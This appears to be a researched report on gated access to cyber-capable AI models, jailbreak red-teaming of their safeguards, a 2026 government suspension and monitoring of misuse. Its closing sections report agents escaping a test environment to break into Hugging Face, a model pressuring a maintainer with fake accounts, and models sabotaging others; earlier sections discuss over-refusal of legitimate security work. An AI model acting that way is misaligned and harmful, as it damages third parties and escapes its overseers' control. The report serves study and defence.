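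The specialised models differ much less from the general ones in skill. OpenAI wrote that it trained GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mainly to be more permissive, not to be much more capable than GPT‑5.5. This supports an argument that the blog monkfrom.earth had made without measurements. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber did receive extra training in finding zero-days and building exploit chains, with mixed results. It beat Sol on ExploitGym and on a test of finding new flaws and judging their severity. Sol did better on ExploitBench within the usual limit of 300 steps, though its lead shrank when OpenAI doubled the limit. Sol also did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to GPT‑5.6‑Cyber's shorter reports.

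Most of the gap between 2% and 95% therefore comes from Sol's refusals. Sol already has much of the skill that Red members are given, and the refusals keep everyone else from using it. An attacker who got past them could use much of that skill without applying for Red membership.

### What members still may not do

OpenAI's rules for members forbid breaking into a system with malicious intent, without permission, or beyond what the permission covers. In May, the company wrote that its safeguards would keep blocking approved users from stealing passwords, hiding in other people's systems and spreading malware.

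One of OpenAI's examples from August comes close to that line. A user asked for a tool that gets past a Mac's protections and reads the Chrome cookies that keep people logged in to websites. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber supplied it, but GPT‑5.5‑Cyber refused, as did Sol with and without Blue access. A thief could use such a tool to take over someone's accounts, and a tester could use it to show a company what a thief would get. With Red access, whether work is allowed depends almost entirely on the owner's permission.

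OpenAI keeps monitoring members after it approves them. Even in Red, it may still block or slow a request, or route it to another model. Reduced refusals are off until an administrator enables them, and users of the Codex app must then switch them on too. This lets a company keep the standard safeguards for its other work.

The rules are tightest for GPT‑6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November. By default, companies can reach it through the API only from network addresses on an approved list. Customers with zero data retention generally need an additional arrangement called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI had warned in April that it might limit its most permissive models where it could see little of how they were used, particularly on other companies' platforms. It offers Daybreak on Amazon Bedrock, but customers there need OpenAI's approval too.

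Members can lose access without misusing anything. OpenAI withdraws individual approval if a member switches off the extra account security or no longer has a qualifying key, and changing plans can also end it. The member then has to fix the problem and reapply, with no guarantee of being approved again.

OpenAI has also removed people because of its own mistake. It found a technical problem in its verification process, took access away from the affected Blue accounts, apologised and told those users to reapply under its current rules. Honest members suddenly lost a tool they had started to rely on. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user describes getting a welcome email and losing access a day later without explanation. OpenAI did not explain in its apology what had gone wrong, so it is unclear whether the fault had let in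 people who should have failed the check.

### Tighter limits on Astra and GPT‑6 Cyber

OpenAI became more selective as its models became more capable. Shortly before releasing GPT‑6 Astra in September, it told reporters that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group included the US government and others responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It planned to watch how Astra behaved with these testers before offering more to Blue members.

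Daybreak organisations got the ordinary version of Astra early, but most of them did not get fewer restrictions on it. ChatGPT subscribers and API customers were due to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Blue members still have the standard safeguards when they use Astra or the newer GPT‑6.2 Astra, GPT‑6.1 Sol and GPT‑6.2 Sol. For less restricted help they have to use another model, such as GPT‑6 Sol or GPT‑6 Luna. Individual researchers can't apply for Red, so they normally can't use OpenAI's strongest models with reduced refusals, even for the defensive work Blue is meant to support. Shao reports that in November OpenAI was extending early tests of Astra for defensive work to more organisations and individual researchers in Blue.

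OpenAI first offered GPT‑6 Cyber to a few Red customers and said it would extend access to the rest over the following weeks. Until then, a company needs approval for Red and then a second approval for the model. OpenAI also trained GPT‑6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, which matters more when a model will attempt nearly anything they ask.

### Project Glasswing and Fairwind

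In April 2026, Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners under Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws in software that much of the world relies on. It promised $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

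On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries were joining the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic picked organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

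Mythos Preview was a general model, so people outside Glasswing could not use it for ordinary programming and research as well as security. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with cyber safeguards lifted, to approved organisations. People without approval could then use Fable 5 for most of their work, and its safeguards mainly restricted riskier security tasks.

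The timing is odd because Anthropic had written only a week earlier that the safeguards needed for such a release did not yet exist, at Anthropic or, as far as it knew, anywhere else. It wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. The wide safety margin on Fable 5 suggests that Anthropic decided to go ahead with less precise safeguards and accept that they would block a lot of legitimate work.

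Anthropic has a second route, the Cyber Verification Program, for some of the people whose work it blocks. In June it said it intended to expand the programme so that many more organisations could use Mythos-class capabilities for specific defensive tasks. This approval is narrower than Glasswing membership. For instance, a hospital group might get help with practice attacks on its own network without getting help with everything else.

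Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September with more than 650 partners. The program gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose technology many others use, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). At first, members got Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a relatively cheap model, and CodeMender, a harness that finds flaws and writes patches. Google argued that the largest models cost too much to run across all of a company's code.

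Google soon gave vetted defenders first access to its largest models as well. Gemini 4 Argon went to a select group of Fairwind members on 1 October (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 29 October (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*). By 10 November, Google had opened Carbon to paying developers and businesses (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*).

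Fairwind members had Carbon for about 12 days before other customers did. Glasswing's first partners had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public could use a comparable Claude model. Twelve days is enough to scan a lot of code, but it is short for an organisation that installs updates once a month.

According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google reviews an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Members may simulate attacks with permission, reverse-engineer programs and analyse malware, but only for defence or academic research. Only their internal security teams may use the cyber models, and members must track which employees do.

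| Programme | Who it is for | Main conditions | What members get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations doing defensive work | Identity or business check; physical key for individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models, but not on Astra |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Businesses doing advanced security testing | Separate approval; company login system | Fewer refusals on Astra and other general models; GPT‑5.6‑Cyber; GPT‑6 Cyber with further approval |
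| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Organisations whose software many people depend on | Anthropic's security requirements | Mythos Preview, from April 2026 |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Organisations with a particular defensive task | Use limited to that task | Mythos-class capabilities, under plans announced in June 2026 |
| Fairwind (Google) | Governments, critical infrastructure, major technology companies | Background check; internal security teams only; no resale | Early access to Gemini models; Argon without cyber guardrails |

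### Who should choose the defenders

A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred to set clear criteria, such as proof of identity, and automate the checks over time. A company that picks members by hand can admit only a limited number, and those it leaves out still have systems to protect. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan adds that criminals will use whatever tools they can get, so the best way to reduce the risk is to equip trusted defenders "at every level" before attackers adapt.

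OpenAI raised a similar objection when the US government was involved in choosing who could first use GPT‑5.6 Sol. It accepted a limited release through a government access process as a short-term step, but argued that this process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from companies, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

Anthropic started with a small group to help fix the software that the most people depended on before attackers could get similar models. In June it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without protections against misuse. Anthropic also lacked good safeguards for a public release, and a small group was easier to supervise while it worked on them.

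Willison, who was not a partner, found this reasonable because he thought the risks were credible and the extra time worth having, though he pointed out that calling a model too dangerous to release is also "a great way to build buzz". The UK AI Security Institute's results for Mythos Preview, published soon afterwards, gave his judgment some independent support.

The two companies disagree less in practice than their statements suggest. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but by June it had admitted only about 200, or at most about one in a thousand. OpenAI chose Astra's first testers itself and did not name them. Its criteria for Daybreak include an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which no automatic check can determine.

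OpenAI's principle works best for Blue, where the tools are less dangerous, so a mistaken approval does less harm. An identity check is weak protection against misuse of the strongest models, because an attacker with no criminal record and a real passport would pass it. By reserving those models for organisations it has reviewed more closely, OpenAI has in effect accepted part of Anthropic's argument.

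### The people left outside

The rules are hardest on people who do security work alone or in small firms. Daybreak's ordinary terms limit it to a company's own security work, so two people who test other companies' security for a living would have to join a separate partner programme to use it for their clients. Axios reports that OpenAI lets Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build its models into their products and services, so the two testers might end up buying the capability from competitors.

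The safety argument for this rule is that if a member could resell access, OpenAI would no longer know who was using the model, and the identity check would mean very little. A large security company can vet and monitor its customers. But a rule that favours companies able to do this also favours companies that are already big, and an Axios headline has called Anthropic and OpenAI "cybersecurity's kingmakers".

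The developers also gain a market for their security models. Shao cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will spend $51.3 billion on AI cybersecurity in 2026, nearly twice as much as in 2025. GPT‑6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth security model of the year, and the company's new head of sales came from the security software business. Organisations apply for Fairwind through their Google Cloud account team, so they must first be Google Cloud customers. A developer that blocks security work on its public model but sells a version that allows it has a commercial reason to block too much.

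None of this shows that the restrictions are a pretext. OpenAI delayed Astra for weeks, which cost it sales, and it states that a purchase does not guarantee admission to Daybreak. But its commercial interest is a good reason to want outside evidence on how much legitimate work the public models refuse. OpenAI itself chose the requests behind the 1.5% figure, and the figure does not show how many of the people who send such requests are defenders.

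Lacking access to the strongest cyber capabilities can hurt a company most in an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response, but the models refused, so it turned to an open-weight Chinese model, according to Forlini. An application for access that takes days to review doesn't help a company during an attack. The open-weight model was available when Hugging Face needed it, but attackers can download it just as easily.

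Companies around the world rely on open-source software maintained by volunteers, many of whom have neither a security team nor a budget. AI developers have responded mainly by offering them help. The Linux Foundation was among Glasswing's first partners, and Anthropic has said that maintainers of critical open-source software will have priority as the project grows. By April, OpenAI had offered free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects. It has since committed $17 million in credits and direct support, and 41 projects are receiving AI-assisted research and expert review. Maintainers, nonprofits and operators of critical infrastructure can also request subsidised access through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, though the company does not guarantee it.

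Flynn also reports $36 million in Google funding for 35 clinics that have given free security support to more than 1,250 American hospitals, public school districts and local utilities. Any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with the public models, so organisations outside Fairwind still get the harness, but not the strongest model.

This support reduces the disadvantage of being excluded, but the developers still mostly decide who gets access. A volunteer whose project they haven't selected can apply for Blue if she has a paid plan and a physical key, but she cannot apply for Red. More access also might not be what she needs most. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, as saying he spends hours a day on security reports, many of them good and written with AI. Anthropic also describes checking, reporting and patching flaws as the bottleneck.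 A paid colleague may help a maintainer in Stenberg's position more than a model that finds more flaws.

### After a company gets in

In *The waitlist is not the control*, a TechRadar opinion piece, Kale (2026) argues that being admitted by a vendor does not make a company ready to use such a model. The developers' checks support this point because they deal mostly with who the company is and how its staff sign in, so a company can pass them all and still run an agent against the wrong server.

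OpenAI advises members to run the models in isolated environments away from the open internet and their most sensitive systems, to state exactly which targets an agent may touch, and to keep people involved in important decisions. It also recommends a Codex setting that reviews an agent's riskier actions before the agent takes them. In August, OpenAI was "strongly encouraging" members to use this setting but did not require it. It did require individuals to use the physical key, which protects the account from outsiders, but mostly left customers to guard against an agent exceeding its limits.

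## How well the safeguards have held up

Vetting users keeps the strongest cyber capabilities from attackers only if attackers can't get the same help from the public model. An attacker who fails vetting can still try to jailbreak that model, using an input that makes it give help its developer meant it to refuse. Many jailbreaks work on one request or a few similar ones, but a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each step of an attack.

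Developers hire specialists, called red-teamers, to look for jailbreaks before attackers find them. The red-teamers' results are the most detailed public evidence of how strong the safeguards are, although the developers release nearly all of it.

### GPT‑5.3‑Codex before its release

Red-teamers spent 3,526 hours on two campaigns before OpenAI released GPT‑5.3‑Codex in February 2026, focusing on the reasoning monitor. OpenAI had attached the monitor to the earlier models GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.2‑Codex and set it to block everything it labelled as high-risk dual use or harmful.

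In the first campaign, the testers received six forbidden requests and looked for a single jailbreak that worked on all of them. They spent 1,375 hours and submitted 21 candidates. Six worked on every request, and another 14 worked on at least four. That is one fully universal jailbreak for every 229 hours of work, or nearly six weeks for one person working full-time. But the groups differed widely in skill. OpenAI noticed that the better groups succeeded sooner, while weaker groups spent longer and found nothing.

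In the second campaign, testers looked for individual dangerous exchanges that the monitor failed to block. They submitted 279 reports over 2,151 hours, and experts confirmed 132 of them, or about one confirmed report for every 16 hours of work. These figures don't give the monitor's miss rate, because testers didn't report the attempts it blocked.

The UK's AISI tested the monitor together with GPT‑5.3‑Codex. After about 10 hours, it had a universal jailbreak that succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests, given up to 200 tries at each. If every try had the same chance of success, a chance of about 0.75% would produce that result. The real chances probably varied, with some requests succeeding early and others never. Still, when an attacker needs dozens of tries, the monitor can flag the account on any of them.

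OpenAI planned to fix the jailbreaks it knew about, but did not delay the release to do so. It argued that new universal jailbreaks would be hard to find, and that it could respond quickly to any that became public. It also argued that users who jailbroke the model would still face detection and enforcement.

Ten hours is little time for a serious attacker, so after AISI's result, the case for the safeguards depends mostly on the argument about enforcement. That argument is partly convincing, because people developing a jailbreak fail often, and repeated failures can get them banned. But OpenAI's account tracking relies heavily on labels from the same monitor that a successful jailbreak defeats, so once the jailbreak works reliably, there may be few new flags to investigate.

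### Fable 5 before its release

Anthropic wanted the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts. It did not expect them to be perfect, and planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. It gave testers realistic tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or writing ransomware, that the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. If Fable 5 failed at one of these tasks, the safeguards were therefore a more likely cause than a lack of skill.

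| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions; some steps of longer attacks |
| Public bug bounty | Similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one simpler task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 | Five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak, about five more on another method | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
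| 10a Labs | Mostly similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours on ransomware | None |

AISI's result is the most worrying. Its first jailbreak took a few hours and worked on questions about both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, AISI sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps as an agent, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. Anthropic does not count this as a universal jailbreak. AISI was still working on the attack when Fable 5 came out, so it might have got further with more time.

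The difference between an answer and a completed attack matters because Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to stop long jobs. When it ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the test of building exploits for known browser flaws, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. An agent can therefore do some forbidden work before the classifiers react. 10a Labs similarly found that the classifiers responded to the overall pattern of an operation once enough of its parts had appeared.

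The bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding jailbreaks, are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Participants could not run heavily automated attacks, because they could not use the API, or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. An API customer could do both. Anthropic's automated attacker could go back and try again, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short attack tasks.

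Another outside partner, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 public jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful requests. Someone who copies a known jailbreak is therefore much less likely to succeed than a team that can develop a new one.

### GPT‑6 Astra and the trend

Four private red-teaming firms tested GPT‑6 Astra before its release in September 2026. OpenAI gave them more information than an ordinary attacker would have, including which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. To qualify as a serious finding, a jailbreak had to unlock help that OpenAI's rules forbid without ruining Astra's ability to build exploits, and the firms found none that qualified.

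Checking the model's remaining ability makes sense, since a jailbreak is of little use if the resulting exploits don't work. But this means the four firms' "none" and the "six" for GPT‑5.3‑Codex are counts of different things. In the earlier campaign, a jailbreak counted if the answers broke the rules, whether or not an attacker could have used them.

OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that led Astra to help develop exploits. The company added protections against them and continued testing. Its automated attackers could read Astra's reasoning and the internal rules for its safeguards, neither of which outsiders can see. The searches were also very large, with one part using an estimated 200,000 hours on a standard AI chip just to run the model under attack.

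Both developers have also run the same test on several of their models, which gives a better idea of the trend. The table shows how often the attacks worked.

| Developer's test | Older model | Next model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: short attack tasks completed | Opus 4.7: 73% | Opus 4.8: 57% | Fable 5: 5% |
| OpenAI: hostile cyber prompts that got unsafe help | GPT‑5.5: 43% | GPT‑5.6 Sol: 41% | GPT‑6 Astra: 8.5% |

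The percentages aren't comparable between developers because Anthropic tested each model together with its classifiers, while OpenAI tested only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also wrote its prompts to defeat earlier models, so comparing Astra with those models exaggerates its improvement. But half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to create Astra's training data, so Astra's score reflects more than practice against the same attacker.

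An 8.5% failure rate can still be a problem if the attacker can keep trying. If ten different prompts each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work about 59% of the time. The true figure would be lower because similar prompts tend to fail together. An attacker would also face the classifiers. Astra also did better than earlier models on a separate OpenAI test, in which attackers adapted over several turns and a single success counted against the model.

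The safeguards on the newest models are therefore probably much harder to defeat than those of early 2026. Some of the improvement came from blocking more requests, including legitimate ones, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's wide safety margin. AISI's results can't confirm the trend, because it tested Fable 5 with new methods over a short period and warned against comparing the time it needed with the times from its tests of other models.

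### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. The next day, a well-known figure claimed on X to have defeated its safety controls, according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*. Researchers at Amazon had also found a way past the safeguards. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that Anthropic's strongest models could be jailbroken, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

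The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An administration official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that officials had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, citing a "national security threat" without further details. The White House AI adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026).

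The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which applied only to Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence to export the two models or give any foreign national access. The order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down, and users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m.

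Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carried Reuters' account of the letter, also reported doubts about the letter's legal basis. Export control experts pointed out that customers use such models remotely, so the software usually doesn't leave the country, and that export rules don't cover remote access. On 18 June, a congressional letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) raised questions about what the order meant for other AI developers.

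The government and Anthropic disagreed mainly about how much the jailbreak had unlocked. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called the jailbreak relatively simple and said other available models could do the same things, while officials maintained that it opened up dangerous cyber capabilities. An official also complained that Anthropic had released Fable 5 knowing a jailbreak was possible, and Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release.

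In its statement that evening, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence from the government. It had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic argued that nobody could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to every company, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

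More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic that Sunday, and the company's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) puts the number of organisations at more than 100. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

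Mythos, which is limited to approved users and has fewer safeguards than Fable, became available again before Fable, the public version. That order makes sense if the main concern was who could use the model. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so a complete bypass of Fable's safeguards would give any member of the public the abilities that Anthropic reserves for approved users.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June after a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that, in more than 99% of cases, the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

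By then, Anthropic had worked with Amazon and the government to review the evidence in more detail. Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT‑5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

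The public evidence favours Anthropic's view of how serious this jailbreak was. Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the answer, but outsiders can check at least part of the claim by running the models it named. The government has published no comparable evidence for its view. Its concern was reasonable, though, because a small bypass can be the first sign of a larger one. The two sides also had little trust in each other. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist.

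In July, Anthropic relaxed its position on finding flaws by giving Opus 5 a looser rule on searching source code than Fable 5 had. The two models' safeguards were otherwise the same.

### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

In June, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity with its Project Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS‑0, for findings that are only informational, to CJS‑4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor scores a jailbreak on four measures:

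- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other public models.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
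- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, scores zero.

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS‑0, however broad or easy to use it is. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the provisional level but never lower it. For example, the assessor might raise the level for a narrow jailbreak that reveals one critical, unknown flaw in software that millions of people use, because its low score for breadth would understate the danger.

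Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability from December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. A jailbreak that leads a model to find the same flaw today rates CJS‑0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects it and attackers gain nothing new.

If Anthropic's tests of Amazon's finding are right, the finding would also rate CJS‑0. Officials who believed it had unlocked dangerous capabilities would have given it a much higher score. The scale alone would not have settled the dispute, but it would have reduced much of it to whether other public models could do the same work, which both sides could test.

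This measure of a jailbreak's severity, like Anthropic's rule on which flaws Fable 5 may find, shifts whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. A jailbreak can then be rated less serious even though no one has fixed it. This is reasonable for a single jailbreak, since an attacker could use the competitor's model instead. But if every developer grades its jailbreaks this way, the least careful developer lowers the standard for all of them.

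Anthropic set up a reporting programme alongside the scale. Security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive reports of flaws. Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to start putting protections in place for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for testing.

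The programme resembles coordinated disclosure for ordinary software, but jailbreaks are harder to repair. The programmer with the photo site can permanently remove her vulnerability by adding one length check. Anthropic's new classifier blocks nearly all uses of one jailbreak technique, but it may not stop the next one, and it interrupts harmless work more often.

### A spying campaign that used Claude Code

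Red-teamers know the rules of the test and usually stop once they have a result, but real attackers have other goals. The most detailed public case of real attackers using a monitored coding agent predates Fable 5. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code that it later attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spy group's attempts to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded against a small number of them. Its members chose the targets, built a harness around Claude Code and jailbroke the model. Claude then examined the targets' systems, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value.

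Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. At its busiest, the AI sent thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.) The AI sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers could not trust its results without checking them.

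The case is good evidence that monitoring can stop an operation that refusal training has failed to prevent. Anthropic could see the activity because it hosted the model. Over ten days, it traced how far the campaign reached, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, no developer could have done any of this, and the victims would have had to notice the break-ins themselves.

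But monitoring did not stop the attackers from stealing private data from some victims. Some accounts may have stayed active for days after the first warning because investigating took time. The campaign was also unusually easy to notice because it moved faster than any human team could. A group that sent a few requests an hour would have been harder to distinguish from an ordinary security team.

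The case is weaker evidence of how well the safeguards of 2026 work. Anthropic responded by expanding its detection and building better classifiers, and Fable 5's classifiers now block much of this work outright. The models available to attackers have also improved, so a similar group that got past the safeguards today would have a more capable agent.

### What caught cases can't show

We can judge monitoring from real attacks only if we know which model the attacker used and who hosted it. An attack that used a downloaded model isn't evidence of whether a hosted model's safeguards work, because the attacker never had to get past them. Many attackers may also use more than one model. Anthropic says it can see only how people use Claude, but it thinks the 2025 campaign probably reflects how attackers use other advanced models too.

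| What the attacker does | What the hosted model's developer knows |
|---|---|
| Asks a hosted model, and the safeguards block the request | Someone made a suspicious request |
| Gets help from a hosted model, and monitoring later detects it | Which account got help, and with what |
| Gets help from a hosted model, and nobody detects it | Nothing that identifies the use as an attack |
| Uses only a downloaded model | Nothing |

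A developer can't count the attacks it misses, so the number it detects doesn't show what share it catches. If it stopped 20 campaigns in a year, it caught 91% of them if attackers ran 22 on its platform, but only 5% if they ran 400. A rise to 40 the following year could mean more attacks, better detection or both.

Monitoring is more likely to catch attackers who work fast, reuse accounts or make obvious requests, so the attackers a developer catches are more careless, on average, than the ones it misses.

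A second source of information would help estimate the total number of campaigns. Suppose investigators who respond to break-ins independently trace 10 campaigns to the same developer's model, and the developer had already caught five of them. This suggests that the developer catches about half of all campaigns, so its own 20 cases would imply a total of about 40. The estimate assumes that the two groups find attacks independently. If both tend to notice the same clumsy attackers, their cases will overlap too much, and the true total will be higher than 40.

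A developer could also test its monitoring directly by having red-teamers run complete mock campaigns against practice targets from ordinary accounts, without warning the staff who investigate misuse. The share of campaigns that staff caught would be the detection rate, at least for attackers who behave like the red-teamers. The tests of GPT‑5.3‑Codex, Fable 5 and Astra mostly measured whether people could get forbidden help from the model. They provide little evidence of how often the developer would have caught those people afterwards, even though OpenAI relied on that detection when it released GPT‑5.3‑Codex with known universal jailbreaks.

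## The risk inside the developer's own systems

The developer's staff train and test a model, and often use it on the company's code, before any customer uses it. Vetting and account bans are designed for customers, not staff. For cybersecurity tests, staff often turn off the model's safeguards.

OpenAI (2026) explained in July that it runs such tests without its usual classifiers so that it can estimate the most a model can do. Even if every tester is honest, an agent may attack a third party's server while trying to finish its task.

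### OpenAI's position in February

When OpenAI released GPT‑5.3‑Codex in February 2026, it wrote that its cybersecurity precautions had so far focused on misuse. It recognised that a model with High cyber skill also created a risk inside the company, because such a model might succeed if it tried to copy itself elsewhere or sabotage research. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT‑5.3‑Codex was inclined to do either.

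OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but the monitor checked the record only after the agent had acted. It could therefore reveal a pattern of bad behaviour but not prevent the first instance. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the internal document where it explains why its protections are sufficient.

OpenAI did not think its Preparedness Framework required more. It conceded that the wording could seem to demand safeguards whenever staff used a model rated High, but said it had meant this to apply only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no robust test of that ability and relied on indirect ones.

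Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deception by AI models, told GPT‑5.3‑Codex to sabotage other models in short exercises, and the model did so better than human experts. Apollo noted that such results weaken any safety argument that relies on a model being unable to do harm.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 700 agents joined the attack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents.

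Other organisations had similar trouble. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a Google Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, and that Anthropic had disclosed comparable incidents. In July, the UK's AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported no resulting harm.

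OpenAI's customers were better protected from this kind of behaviour than OpenAI itself. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran in the ordinary ChatGPT harness with the usual instructions. OpenAI had been monitoring many training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the break-in.

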